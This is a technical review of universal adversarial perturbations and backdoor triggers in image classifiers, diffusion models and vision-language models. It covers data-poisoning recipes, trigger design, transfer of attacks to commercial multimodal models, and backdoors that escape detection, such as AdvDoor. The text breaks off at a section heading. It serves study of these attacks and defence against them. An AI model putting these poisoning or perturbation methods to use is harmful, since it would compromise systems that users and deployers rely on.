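# Universal adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers under one threat model, and how defences against them are compared

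## How one pattern can mislead a network on many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a neural network err on most of the inputs an attacker adds it to. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. For these networks, the pattern is either a faint texture spread over the whole picture or a small patch in one part of it. The same pixel changes that make a network mislabel a dog will usually make it mislabel a bus too, so an attacker who has such a pattern can use it on new pictures without further computation.

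An attacker has two ways to get a pattern that misleads a network on many inputs. One is to search for a pattern that works on an already trained network, which researchers call a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). The other is to interfere with training so that the network learns to respond to a pattern the attacker chose beforehand. This is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats both as cases of the same threat, because in both the attacker applies one pattern to many inputs of a deployed network.

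### Margins and budgets

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. Write s(x, j) for the score of class j on input x, k(x) for the class that wins, and y for the true class. The margin is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max over j ≠ y of s(x, j)

A positive margin means the network's answer is correct. If a picture of a cat scores 6.1 for cat, 4.8 for dog and 0.3 for truck, the margin is 1.3, and an attacker has to change the pixels in a way that closes that gap.

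A perturbation v is a change added to an input x, so the network receives x + v. Without a limit on v the problem is trivial, because an attacker could paste a different picture over the original. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget ε, usually the largest change allowed to any single value, written ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each one move up or down by at most eight steps, which is hard to see.

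An ordinary adversarial attack computes a new perturbation for each picture. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for the perturbation v, within the budget, that minimises the loss L(x + v, t; θ). Here x is the picture, θ is the network's weights, and the loss measures how far the output is from t. One step along the gradient gives a rough solution (FGSM). Taking several steps, and bringing the perturbation back within the budget after each one, gives a better solution (PGD).

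### The universal version

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single v could serve for nearly all pictures. Their definition has two conditions. The pattern must stay within the budget, and for pictures x drawn at random from some distribution,

P[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of pictures on which the attacker can afford to fail. This is the untargeted form: any change of answer counts. In the targeted form the attacker wants one particular class t every time, so the condition becomes P[ k(x + v) = t ] ≥ 1 − δ, for pictures that do not already belong to t. The targeted form asks for more, since it is no use to the attacker if the dog becomes a teapot when t is "ostrich".

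Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations by adding up small changes, one picture at a time, and tested them on six classifiers of the time. With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a single pattern changed the answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation pictures, depending on the classifier. None of these pictures had been used to compute the pattern.

This was surprising because having to use one pattern for every input limits the attacker. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by v, where v is between −4 and 4, and that picture A has margin 3 − v and picture B has margin 3 + v. If the attacker can choose v separately for each picture, v = 4 for A and v = −4 for B reduce both margins to −1. If v must be the same for both, the attacker can make only one margin negative, and reducing it to −1 raises the other to 7. Perturbations chosen separately for each input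 (sample-wise perturbations) are always at least as damaging as a shared one. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a proof of accuracy against sample-wise perturbations therefore also holds against universal ones, though it may be far too pessimistic.

### One threat model, two attacks

The shared threat model fits in two lines:

- A universal adversarial attack holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the pattern v.
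- A backdoor attack fixes the pattern v and changes the weights θ, usually through poisoned training data.

Pang and colleagues cover both attacks with a single objective. The attacker minimises the average of L(x + v, t; θ) over many inputs x, and may vary both v and θ. The pattern v must stay within its budget, and the altered network must give nearly the same outputs as the original on ordinary inputs. The problem becomes the search for a targeted UAP if θ is fixed, or backdoor training if v is fixed. Changing the input reduces what Pang and colleagues call fidelity, since the picture looks less like the original, while changing the model reduces specificity, since it may affect inputs that the attacker did not mean to target.

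An attacker can vary both the pattern and the network. An early backdoor attack, TrojanNN, fixed only the outline of the trigger, such as an Apple logo, and computed the pixel values inside it from the network. Pang and colleagues optimise the two jointly and find that each makes the other more effective. The two lines above therefore describe the ends of a range, and most published attacks are at one end or the other.

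A defender can't tell from the attack at test time which route the attacker took. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls a UAP a "ghost" backdoor, one that a network has even though nobody put it there. A defender who finds a pattern that works therefore needs a separate test to learn whether someone planted it.

### Counting successes

Papers on these attacks often use three measures, which a small example can distinguish. The example has 1,000 test pictures, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "bird".

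Without the pattern, the network labels 930 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. With the pattern, its answer changes on 800 pictures, so the fooling rate is 80%. Of the 900 pictures that show no bird, the network labels 630 as "bird" when the pattern is added, so the attack success rate is 70%.

The fooling rate is the share of inputs for which adding the pattern changes the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. If the network mistook a frog for a cat and the pattern corrects this, the image still counts as fooled. A fooling rate of 80% therefore does not imply an accuracy of exactly 20%.

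Papers also define the attack success rate differently. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, as the example does. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, and Gao and colleagues average over all test inputs. If 95 of the 100 birds are still classified as birds, this second definition gives 725 out of 1,000, or 72.5%. The difference is small when an attack works but matters more when it fails. A pattern with no effect on a perfect ten-class network scores 0% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

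### BadNets, the standard backdoor

Most later work uses the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as its reference. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who has an outside company train a network and accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on held-out pictures. A dishonest trainer can pass that check and still plant a backdoor. The trainer copies some of the training pictures, stamps a small mark on each copy, gives the copies the false label it wants, and trains as usual. On handwritten digits, the mark was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of the marked digits.

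The next experiment used photographs of US road signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. However, the bomb backdoor reduced accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful user might well notice.

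In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to assign every sign marked with a yellow square to a random wrong class. As a control, they also tested the square on a network without the backdoor, where it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%. The square can harm any network's accuracy because it covers part of the sign, but nearly all of its effect on the backdoored network comes from the training. Gu and colleagues also found neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, so the network had in effect learned to detect it.

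They contrast backdoors with UAPs in the same terms. Adversarial inputs are "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is something the attacker adds. They therefore argue that backdoors would remain a threat even if somebody made networks immune to adversarial examples, because a network's purpose is to recognise some property of an input and treat it specially. That seems right for visible patches, but it is less obvious for faint triggers, which look much more like the perturbations that such a defence would have to handle.

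### How much poison, and with which labels

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set. In the digit experiments a rate of 10% was enough, but the attacker there ran the whole training and had little reason to poison fewer examples. The attack can work at much lower rates. When Turner and colleagues reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, 75 poisoned pictures were enough, a rate of 0.15%. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on face recognition that used about 50 poisoned samples against some 600,000 clean ones, a rate below 0.01%, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. One of the triggers was a pair of reading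 glasses that anybody could put on.

All of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned pictures carry the target label whatever they show. The wrong labels make the attacks easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, starting with those that fit their labels worst. About 20 of the first 300 or so were poisoned, and a person looking through them would see a plane labelled "bird" and become suspicious.

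A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only pictures whose labels are correct. The naive version mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one class out of ten. This is because a network can already recognise a bird by its shape and plumage, so learning that a mark in the corner also means "bird" doesn't help it classify the training pictures.

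Turner and colleagues made the poisoned pictures hard to recognise without the trigger, so that the trigger became the easiest thing to learn. One version uses a generative model to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The more effective version adds an adversarial perturbation computed on a separate network, so a method for attacking trained networks also helps plant backdoors in new ones. With 75 such pictures, success exceeded 50% on half of the classes. Even so, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks in general as needing a higher poisoning rate and reaching a lower success rate. Turner and colleagues report poisoning rates as a share of the target class, so poisoning 6% of one CIFAR-10 class means poisoning 0.6% of the training set.

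### Where the two attacks differ

The common definition leaves four practical differences between a UAP and a trigger.

- Access. To compute a UAP the attacker needs the trained network, or one similar enough for the pattern to carry over, plus some sample pictures. A backdoor attacker needs a way into the training data, the training process or the weights. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoors are the only attacks that require control over both training and test data.
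- Size. A UAP normally spreads over the whole picture within a small budget. A patch changes a few pixels by any amount, and turning a black pixel white uses 255/255, far outside a budget of 8/255. A guarantee that holds up to some small ε therefore covers faint triggers and leaves out the classic BadNets square.
- Freedom of choice. The network dictates what a UAP looks like. A trigger can be nearly anything, as Gao and colleagues stress, which is why a sticker or a pair of glasses will serve and why triggers cope better with changes of lighting and viewpoint. The freedom shrinks once the attacker also wants the trigger to be invisible.
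- Success rate. Gao and colleagues put triggers well ahead, above all when the attacker wants a particular class. The figures given so far fit this, with over 99% on digits and 90–94% on stop signs against 78–94% for UAPs, but they are not like for like. The UAP figures count any change of answer, on networks with 1,000 classes, while the BadNets figures count one specified wrong answer on much easier tasks.

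A trigger can also be fainter in training than in use. Turner and colleagues trained networks on a faint version of their corner pattern, then tested them on the full-strength version. Wherever the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one worked almost always. Someone inspecting the training data may therefore be looking for a much weaker pattern than the one the attacker will use.

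### Triggers outside the model

Even an ordinary patch is only loosely "one pattern, added to many inputs", because it replaces the pixels beneath it, so the amount it adds differs from picture to picture. A white square changes a dark corner a great deal and a bright sky hardly at all. In the digit experiments the patch added the same amount every time, because the corner was black in every clean picture. On photographs, treating a patch as a fixed v is an approximation. Triggers that bend the picture slightly, one of the types in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, have no fixed v.

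Source-specific backdoors use a single pattern but respond to it only on inputs from one class. Their pattern still fits the threat model because, as *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) notes, all the affected inputs share the same trigger. But a defender who averages over all classes may see little effect.

When a trigger varies from input to input, an attacker can mislead a network on nearly every input even though no universal perturbation exists. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to produce a different trigger for every picture, and trained the classifier to ignore triggers made for other pictures. The classifier assigned pictures with their own triggers to the target class more than 99% of the time on all three datasets. When pictures carried triggers made for other pictures, it still classified 88.2% correctly on CIFAR-10, 95.3%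 on handwritten digits and 96.8% on German road signs.

Nguyen and Tran call the shared trigger the "Achilles heel" of earlier backdoors, because a defender can search for one pattern that works on a whole set of clean pictures, and many defences do this. Published tests rarely challenge the assumption that the trigger is shared. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches.

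## Attack experiments on normally trained networks

Researchers found universal perturbations by experiment and explained them afterwards. Most attacks on unpoisoned networks still use the same basic method as the first one. They adjust a single pattern until it fools the network on enough of a sample of images, then test it on images not used in the search.

### The original algorithm

A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which two classes tie for the highest score, so an input that crosses it gets a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their pattern v out of small pushes across this boundary:

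1. Start with v = 0 and a set X of sample pictures.
2. Take a picture x from X and add the current v. If its label has already changed, go on to the next picture.
3. If the label has not changed, find the smallest extra push r that changes it, meaning the shortest r for which k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x).
4. Add r to v. If the sum exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the budget. With a budget of 10 per pixel value, an entry that has grown to 13 goes back to 10.
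5. After the last picture, count how many pictures in X the pattern fools. Stop if the share has reached the target 1 − δ, and otherwise go through X again.

The algorithm often needs more than one pass, because a push that fools one picture can undo the effect on another, and step 4 can cut a push short. No method solves step 3 exactly for deep networks, so the algorithm uses a fast approximation. It stops at the first pattern that is small enough and fools enough pictures, rather than looking for the smallest, so shuffling the pictures gives a different pattern each time. Five patterns computed this way for the network GoogLeNet were almost perpendicular to one another.

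The main runs used 10,000 sample pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Fooling rates were at most 2.4 percentage points lower on new pictures than on these. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried limiting the pattern's length to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 2,000, when an average picture has a length of about 50,000. Fooling rates on new pictures were then 82.0% to 90.3%. With only 500 sample pictures, less than one per class, the pattern still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures, compared with 78.9% with the full set.

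### Transfer between networks

A pattern computed on one network often worked on others. The table gives the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured with a budget of 10, rounded to whole percentages. Each row is a network they computed a pattern on, and each column is a network they tested it on.

| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
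| CaffeNet | 93% | 74% | 40% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| VGG-F | 72% | 94% | 42% | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| VGG-16 | 56% | 63% | 78% | 73% | 63% | 57% |
| VGG-19 | 57% | 64% | 74% | 78% | 58% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 46% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 84% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 44% | 46% | 39% | 40% | 46% | 79% |

On average, a pattern fooled the network it was made for on 84% of pictures and the other networks on 52%. Transfer also depended on direction. The VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 63% of pictures, while the ResNet-152 pattern fooled VGG-16 on only 47%. An attacker who can't see the target network therefore benefits from choosing a good stand-in. All six networks are convolutional, were trained on the same photographs, and are about a decade old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

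### Why one pattern can work: shared curvature

A random pattern of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of pictures, while a universal pattern of the same length fooled it on 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most pictures. The decision boundaries around different pictures must therefore have something in common that the universal pattern exploits.

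*Universal adversarial perturbations* first explains why one pattern can fool a network on many pictures by the direction of the decision boundary. For each picture x, the shortest push r(x) that changes the label points straight at the boundary. These pushes are mostly combinations of a small number of directions. If they were unrelated from picture to picture, no shared pattern could do much better than noise. A random pattern drawn from the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of new pictures, far more than noise did but far fewer than the 85% fooled by the universal perturbation.

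*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) treated this mathematically and found that direction alone was not enough. Suppose each r(x) has length 1 and they all lie close to an m-dimensional subspace. If the boundary is flat near each picture, there is a direction v, with length of order √m, such that most pictures change label under either v or −v. Random noise needs a length of order √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so v can be much shorter than the noise when m is small. In deep networks, however, m is larger than the number of classes, and the guarantee becomes weak. Some pictures may also need v and others −v, which is the difficulty seen earlier with pictures A and B, where a change that lowered one margin raised the other. With a linear classifier and two equally common classes, a single pattern fools only half the pictures.

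A curved boundary avoids this problem. Suppose the nearest point of the boundary is one unit ahead of a picture, and the attacker moves the picture sideways. If the boundary is flat, the picture never reaches it. But if the boundary bends back towards the picture, so that it is only 1 − t²/4 ahead after a sideways move of t, the picture reaches it at t = 2, whether it moves left or right. A sideways pattern can therefore fool pictures on both sides of a boundary, provided that the boundary bends towards all of them in the same direction.

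The theorem requires an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every picture, the boundary bends towards the picture with curvature at least κ in all but a share β of directions. There is then a single pattern v that changes the label on at least 1 − δ − β of pictures, with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) · κ⁻¹ + κ^(−1/2)

where the distance from picture to boundary is the unit of length. The stronger the curvature, the smaller the pattern can be. The proof works by drawing v at random from the subspace, which suggests a simple experiment.

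Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the attack on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how the network's decision boundary curves near 100 training pictures, kept the directions with the strongest average curvature, and drew random patterns from them. These patterns fooled the network on nearly 85% of new pictures, at one fifth of the length random noise would need. The original algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 pictures. Random patterns drawn from the r(x) directions, which ignore curvature, did much worse. The original algorithm's patterns also lay in strongly curved directions, although that algorithm doesn't use curvature.

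The curved directions for LeNet partly coincided with those for another network, which would explain why patterns transfer. The large number of such directions would also explain why retraining a network on a few known patterns leaves it open to others. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, restate the argument that strong curvature limits how far away the boundary can be in a given direction, and that if this limit holds for most pictures in the same direction, a universal perturbation must exist. A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), likewise states that most of a UAP's energy lies in the shared high-curvature directions. The evidence is good for classifiers of that period, though the most direct test, which used random patterns, was run on a single small network.

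### What the patterns contain

The geometric account identifies which directions work, but not what a network detects in them. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using targeted perturbations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They computed universal and sample-wise perturbations by the same gradient method, so the two differed only in whether a perturbation was shared across images.

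When enlarged for viewing, a universal pattern aimed at "bird" contains shapes that people recognise as birds, while a sample-wise pattern looks like noise. To check that the network responds to these shapes, Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches from a pattern and tested each separately. The patches that worked best also looked most like the target class. Universal patterns kept some of their effect when shifted across the picture, but sample-wise patterns did no better than chance (10% for ten classes) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

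Park and colleagues tested whether universal perturbations, which can look like the class they target, carry more information about that class than sample-wise perturbations do. For each type, they built a training set in which only the perturbations were informative. They chose a class at random for each picture, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a truck might thus be labelled "bird" only because of the faint pattern added to it. They then trained a new network on each set and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels. Accuracy was 74.5% with sample-wise perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones.

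Sample-wise perturbations therefore contain a lot of information about the classes that people can't see, and universal ones contain much less. When Park and colleagues computed each perturbation over 16 pictures instead of one, accuracy had already fallen from 74.5% to 34.3%, but recognisable shapes appeared clearly only from about 64 pictures. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than sample-wise ones.

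In both accounts, a shared pattern can't use anything peculiar to one picture, so it has to rely on whatever moves most pictures across the boundary. In the geometric account that is a limited set of curved directions, and in the experiments of Park and colleagues it is a coarse outline of the target class. Jetley and colleagues link the two accounts with their finding that the patterns that mislead a network are also essential to its correct answers.

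Otherwise, the curvature theorem matches Park and colleagues' results only loosely. The theorem is about any change of label, while Park and colleagues chose the target class in advance, and the theorem doesn't explain why a pattern aimed at "bird" should look like a bird. Jetley and colleagues, however, describe their class patterns as unintelligible to people. The findings on transfer are compatible, because shared curvature is a reason for universal patterns to transfer at all, and Park and colleagues found only that they transfer less well than sample-wise ones when the attacker wants a particular class.

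### When the pattern arrives distorted

All the experiments so far added the pattern to the picture exactly as computed. An attacker who puts a sticker on a camera lens or transmits a signal to a radio receiver cannot guarantee this, because the pattern may arrive rotated, shifted or faded. To test how much this matters, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, distorted each pattern in 738 random ways and calculated the share of distorted copies that still fooled the network on at least 60% of test pictures.

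For a standard UAP on ImageNet, that share was 0.0% with rotations of up to 20 degrees and 35.9% with shifts of up to two pixels. Xu and Singh then included the distortions in the search. At each step, their method distorts the current pattern in many random ways, adds every version to a batch of pictures, and changes the pattern to raise the average loss. The resulting patterns scored 93.2% and 97.1% on the same two tests. On the most demanding test, which mixed rotation, shifting, shearing, scaling and lighting changes, the standard pattern scored 0.0% and the robust one 86.4%.

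The 60% threshold makes the standard patterns look weaker than they are, since a copy that fools the network on 55% of pictures counts as a failure. This may be why the result seems to contradict Park and colleagues' finding that universal patterns keep part of their effect when shifted.

The attacker does not need to know which distortion to expect. A pattern trained on a general mixture of spatial, colour and frequency changes still worked in 73.3% of cases after JPEG compression and in 78.8% with simulated fog. A pattern trained only for fog worked in 95.2% of cases with fog but in 3.9% after JPEG compression. When Xu and Singh moved robust patterns from one convolutional network to another, 65% to 80% of distorted copies still passed the test. The share was 32% to 43% when either network was a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the picture into patches and relates them to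 one another.

Xu and Singh could not print suitable transparent stickers, so their image results come from simulation. They did run a physical test by radio, against a network that predicts the state of a 5G channel at a base station. A robust pattern sent over the air lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the predictions by a median of 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for a standard UAP and 1.84 for random noise.

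### Results on recent models

Image classifiers of several designs remain vulnerable to recent attacks. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm recombines and randomly alters a population of candidate patterns, favouring those that cause many errors while staying faint. After 64 rounds, one pattern lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 40.6% for GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% for ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The transformer lost the least accuracy, but a short run of one algorithm is weak evidence that it is harder to attack.

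Much of the newer work is about vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in words. Many of them process the picture with a CLIP-family encoder. CLIP training teaches an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar internal codes. A pattern that disturbs these codes may therefore disturb every model that uses them.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed one pattern from a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders, with a budget of 12/255. Each step used a few encoders, favouring those the pattern had disturbed least so far, and pushed the code of x + v away from that of x. They then tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool. They defined success as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over eight collections of pictures, success was 48.4% with one encoder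 in the pool, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64.

The same pattern also harmed four vision-language models, none of which was used in the search. Their scores on a standard captioning test fell by between 28.6% (MiniGPT-4) and 64.1% (BLIP-2). The damage varied with the task, and MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4.0% on one set of questions about pictures. The patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering, although the search had no target. However, CLIP encoders associate some of them with unrelated things such as cheese, so what a person sees in a pattern may be quite different from what the network associates with it.

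Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, attacked commercial models whose weights are secret. Their targeted attack tries to make the model describe any picture as if it were a target picture chosen by the attacker. For each of 100 targets, they computed a pattern on open encoders from 20 sample pictures, with a budget of 16/255, and tested it on 30 new ones. An attack succeeds if an automatic judge rates the similarity between the captions of the attacked picture and the target picture above 0.3. The table compares their universal attack with FOA-Attack, a sample-wise method.

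| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, new pictures | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| Universal, pictures used in the search | 85.5% | 75.5% | 25.0% |
| Sample-wise, pictures used in the search | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| Sample-wise pattern reused on new pictures | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

The sample-wise patterns are nearly useless on any other picture, so we can infer little about universal attacks from a high sample-wise score. The number of sample pictures matters, as it did in 2016. On GPT-4o, success on new pictures rose from 9.0% with two to 61.7% with 20. The similarity threshold is also lenient. GPT-4o's captions contained at least one of the target's three keywords in 52.0% of cases, but all three in only 9.9%.

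GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are several generations old. For newer models, the clearest figures come from sample-wise attacks, which compute a separate perturbation for each image. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% over three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Faint perturbations can still steer recent commercial models, but these results don't show that a single perturbation shared across images would.

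Research on universal attacks against multimodal models is recent. *LAMP* (2026), which computes universal patterns for tasks involving several pictures at once, describes earlier work on such models as limited. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal image pattern with a fixed word substitution in the accompanying text. The terminology is not yet settled. *VisInject* (2026) uses "universal" to mean that one picture works with many different prompts. It scores disruption of the model's answer separately from injection of the attacker's content, much like the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers.

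Visible patches give an attacker much finer control. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, attacked BLIP, a captioning model that divides each picture into 577 patches. Altering 7 of them made BLIP produce a chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases. The attacker needed full access to the model and could change the pixels in those patches by any amount, and each test set held only 50 pictures, so the result can't be compared with those for faint patterns.

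### What an attack can establish

Let A(v) be a network's accuracy on a fixed set of pictures after the attacker adds v to all of them. The network's robustness to shared patterns within budget ε is the lowest accuracy that any of them can cause:

R(ε) = min over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε of A(v)

An attack supplies one pattern v, and R(ε) is at most A(v) because R(ε) is the minimum. The pattern of Wang and colleagues, for example, cuts the accuracy of ResNet-50 to 30.9%, so R(ε) for that pattern size is at most 30.9%, and a better search might find a pattern that cuts accuracy further. A fooling rate gives a looser limit. If a network has 93% clean accuracy and a pattern fools it on 80% of pictures, at most 20% can keep a correct label and at most 7% can change from a wrong label to the correct one, so accuracy is at most 27%. Sample-wise attacks set no upper limit on R(ε), because they use a different perturbation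 for each picture.

A failed attack does not show that a network is robust, because A(v) can stay close to the clean accuracy for the perturbation tried even if another perturbation would lower it much further. AdvCLIP, an older universal attack, succeeded only about 3% of the time on nine encoders, while Huang and colleagues reached 75.6% on the same encoders. Tests with AdvCLIP alone would have made them look almost immune. Sample-wise attacks on Claude show the same pattern. The best one that Lu and colleagues tried in January 2026 succeeded 18.0% of the time, and by May a new method succeeded about 70% of the time or more on Claude 4.6 and 4.7.

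## Poisoning experiments and the overlap between the two kinds of pattern

A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger, including a UAP computed on a clean network. Such a pattern already misleads clean networks to some degree, and poisoning makes it more reliable. Researchers have also found small patches that work like planted triggers on networks nobody has poisoned. A high success rate on a poisoned network therefore doesn't by itself show how much the poisoning contributed.

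### UAPs as triggers

Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, were early users of an optimised trigger. An existing clean-label attack with an arbitrary patch had succeeded only 1.1% of the time on a standard collection of video clips, so they used a patch optimised to push clips towards the target class. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDoor*, poisoned training data with a targeted UAP and reached a success rate of about 98%. Detection methods that caught every network with a patch backdoor caught only about 37% of those with the AdvDoor backdoor. Later comparisons of defences use AdvDoor as a test case.

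A UAP should also need less poisoning than an arbitrary trigger. Suppose a clean network scores a picture of a truck 5 points higher for "truck" than for "bird". A white square in the corner changes neither score, so the poisoning has to close the whole 5-point gap. A UAP aimed at "bird" might already close 3 points of it, leaving 2 for the poisoning. Training doesn't add up this neatly, but the principle is the same.

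Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, compared three triggers as the number of poisoned images fell: a BadNets patch, an image blended over the original, and a UAP. The UAP still worked relatively well at low poisoning rates, which they attributed to having computed it on a network trained on the victim's entire training set. An attacker who can see only part of that set would lose some of the advantage.

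### Silent Killer

In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) tested UAP triggers under stricter conditions. The attacker can't change any labels and may alter only 1% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the poison and the trigger must both stay within a limit of 16/255. The trigger is a UAP computed on a separate clean network. It only has to make the model classify images from one source class as one target class, which is easier than doing so for images from every class.

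The plain version of the attack adds the trigger to pictures of the target class. Lederer and colleagues tested it on all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits, with a larger budget of 64/255, and on 24 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Average success was 78.7% on digits and between 82.4% and 96.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network. Success was much lower for some pairs. For example, the attack made the network read a 3 as a 1 only 24.7% of the time. Lederer and colleagues suggest, much as Turner and colleagues did for other clean-label attacks, that the ordinary features of the target class are sometimes too easy to learn.

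Their full method therefore also adjusts the poisoned pictures, so that training on them changes the weights in roughly the direction that would make the trigger work. The average success rate rose to 97.0% on digits and to between 90.7% and 98.5% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the plain version's.

The trigger was the same in both versions, so the gain of 18 points on digits must come from better poisoning. In another comparison, which is harder to interpret, Lederer and colleagues kept the poisoning method fixed and replaced an arbitrary coloured patch with an optimised one of the same size. Average success on CIFAR-10 rose from 32.6% to 78.3%. The optimised patch may have been easier to plant, but it may also mislead networks that haven't been poisoned. In one experiment they plot how well the trigger works without poisoning, but the success rates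 given here don't subtract that baseline.

The attack often worked when the victim used a different kind of network from the attacker's. Triggers and poison computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded 81.6% of the time against VGG11 and 90.9% against MobileNetV2, but those computed on MobileNetV2 succeeded only 32.4% of the time against ResNet-18. In a small trial with larger images, using ten ImageNet classes and a single pair, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

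### UIBDiffusion

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A backdoor makes such a model produce one particular picture chosen by the attacker whenever the starting noise contains the trigger. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *UIBDiffusion*, computed a UAP-like pattern against an ordinary image classifier and then used it to poison diffusion models.

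With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's picture every time. At the same poisoning rate, VillanDiffusion, an earlier attack whose trigger was a visible pair of glasses, succeeded 56% of the time. The new trigger was also much fainter, and its largest change to any pixel value was less than a tenth of the largest change made by earlier triggers.

The argument about closing part of the gap in advance doesn't explain this result, because a diffusion model has no target class and an unpoisoned one would not be expected to generate the attacker's chosen cat. In tests by Han and colleagues, the similarity between an unpoisoned model's output and the attacker's picture was close to zero. They attribute the trigger's success to how clearly it shifts the distribution of the starting noise, which gives the model something to learn from. A UAP computed with the original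 2016 algorithm shifted the noise less and succeeded 43.75% of the time. UIBDiffusion therefore seems to use the method for computing UAPs without relying much on the weakness that makes them work on classifiers.

### Natural backdoors in unpoisoned networks

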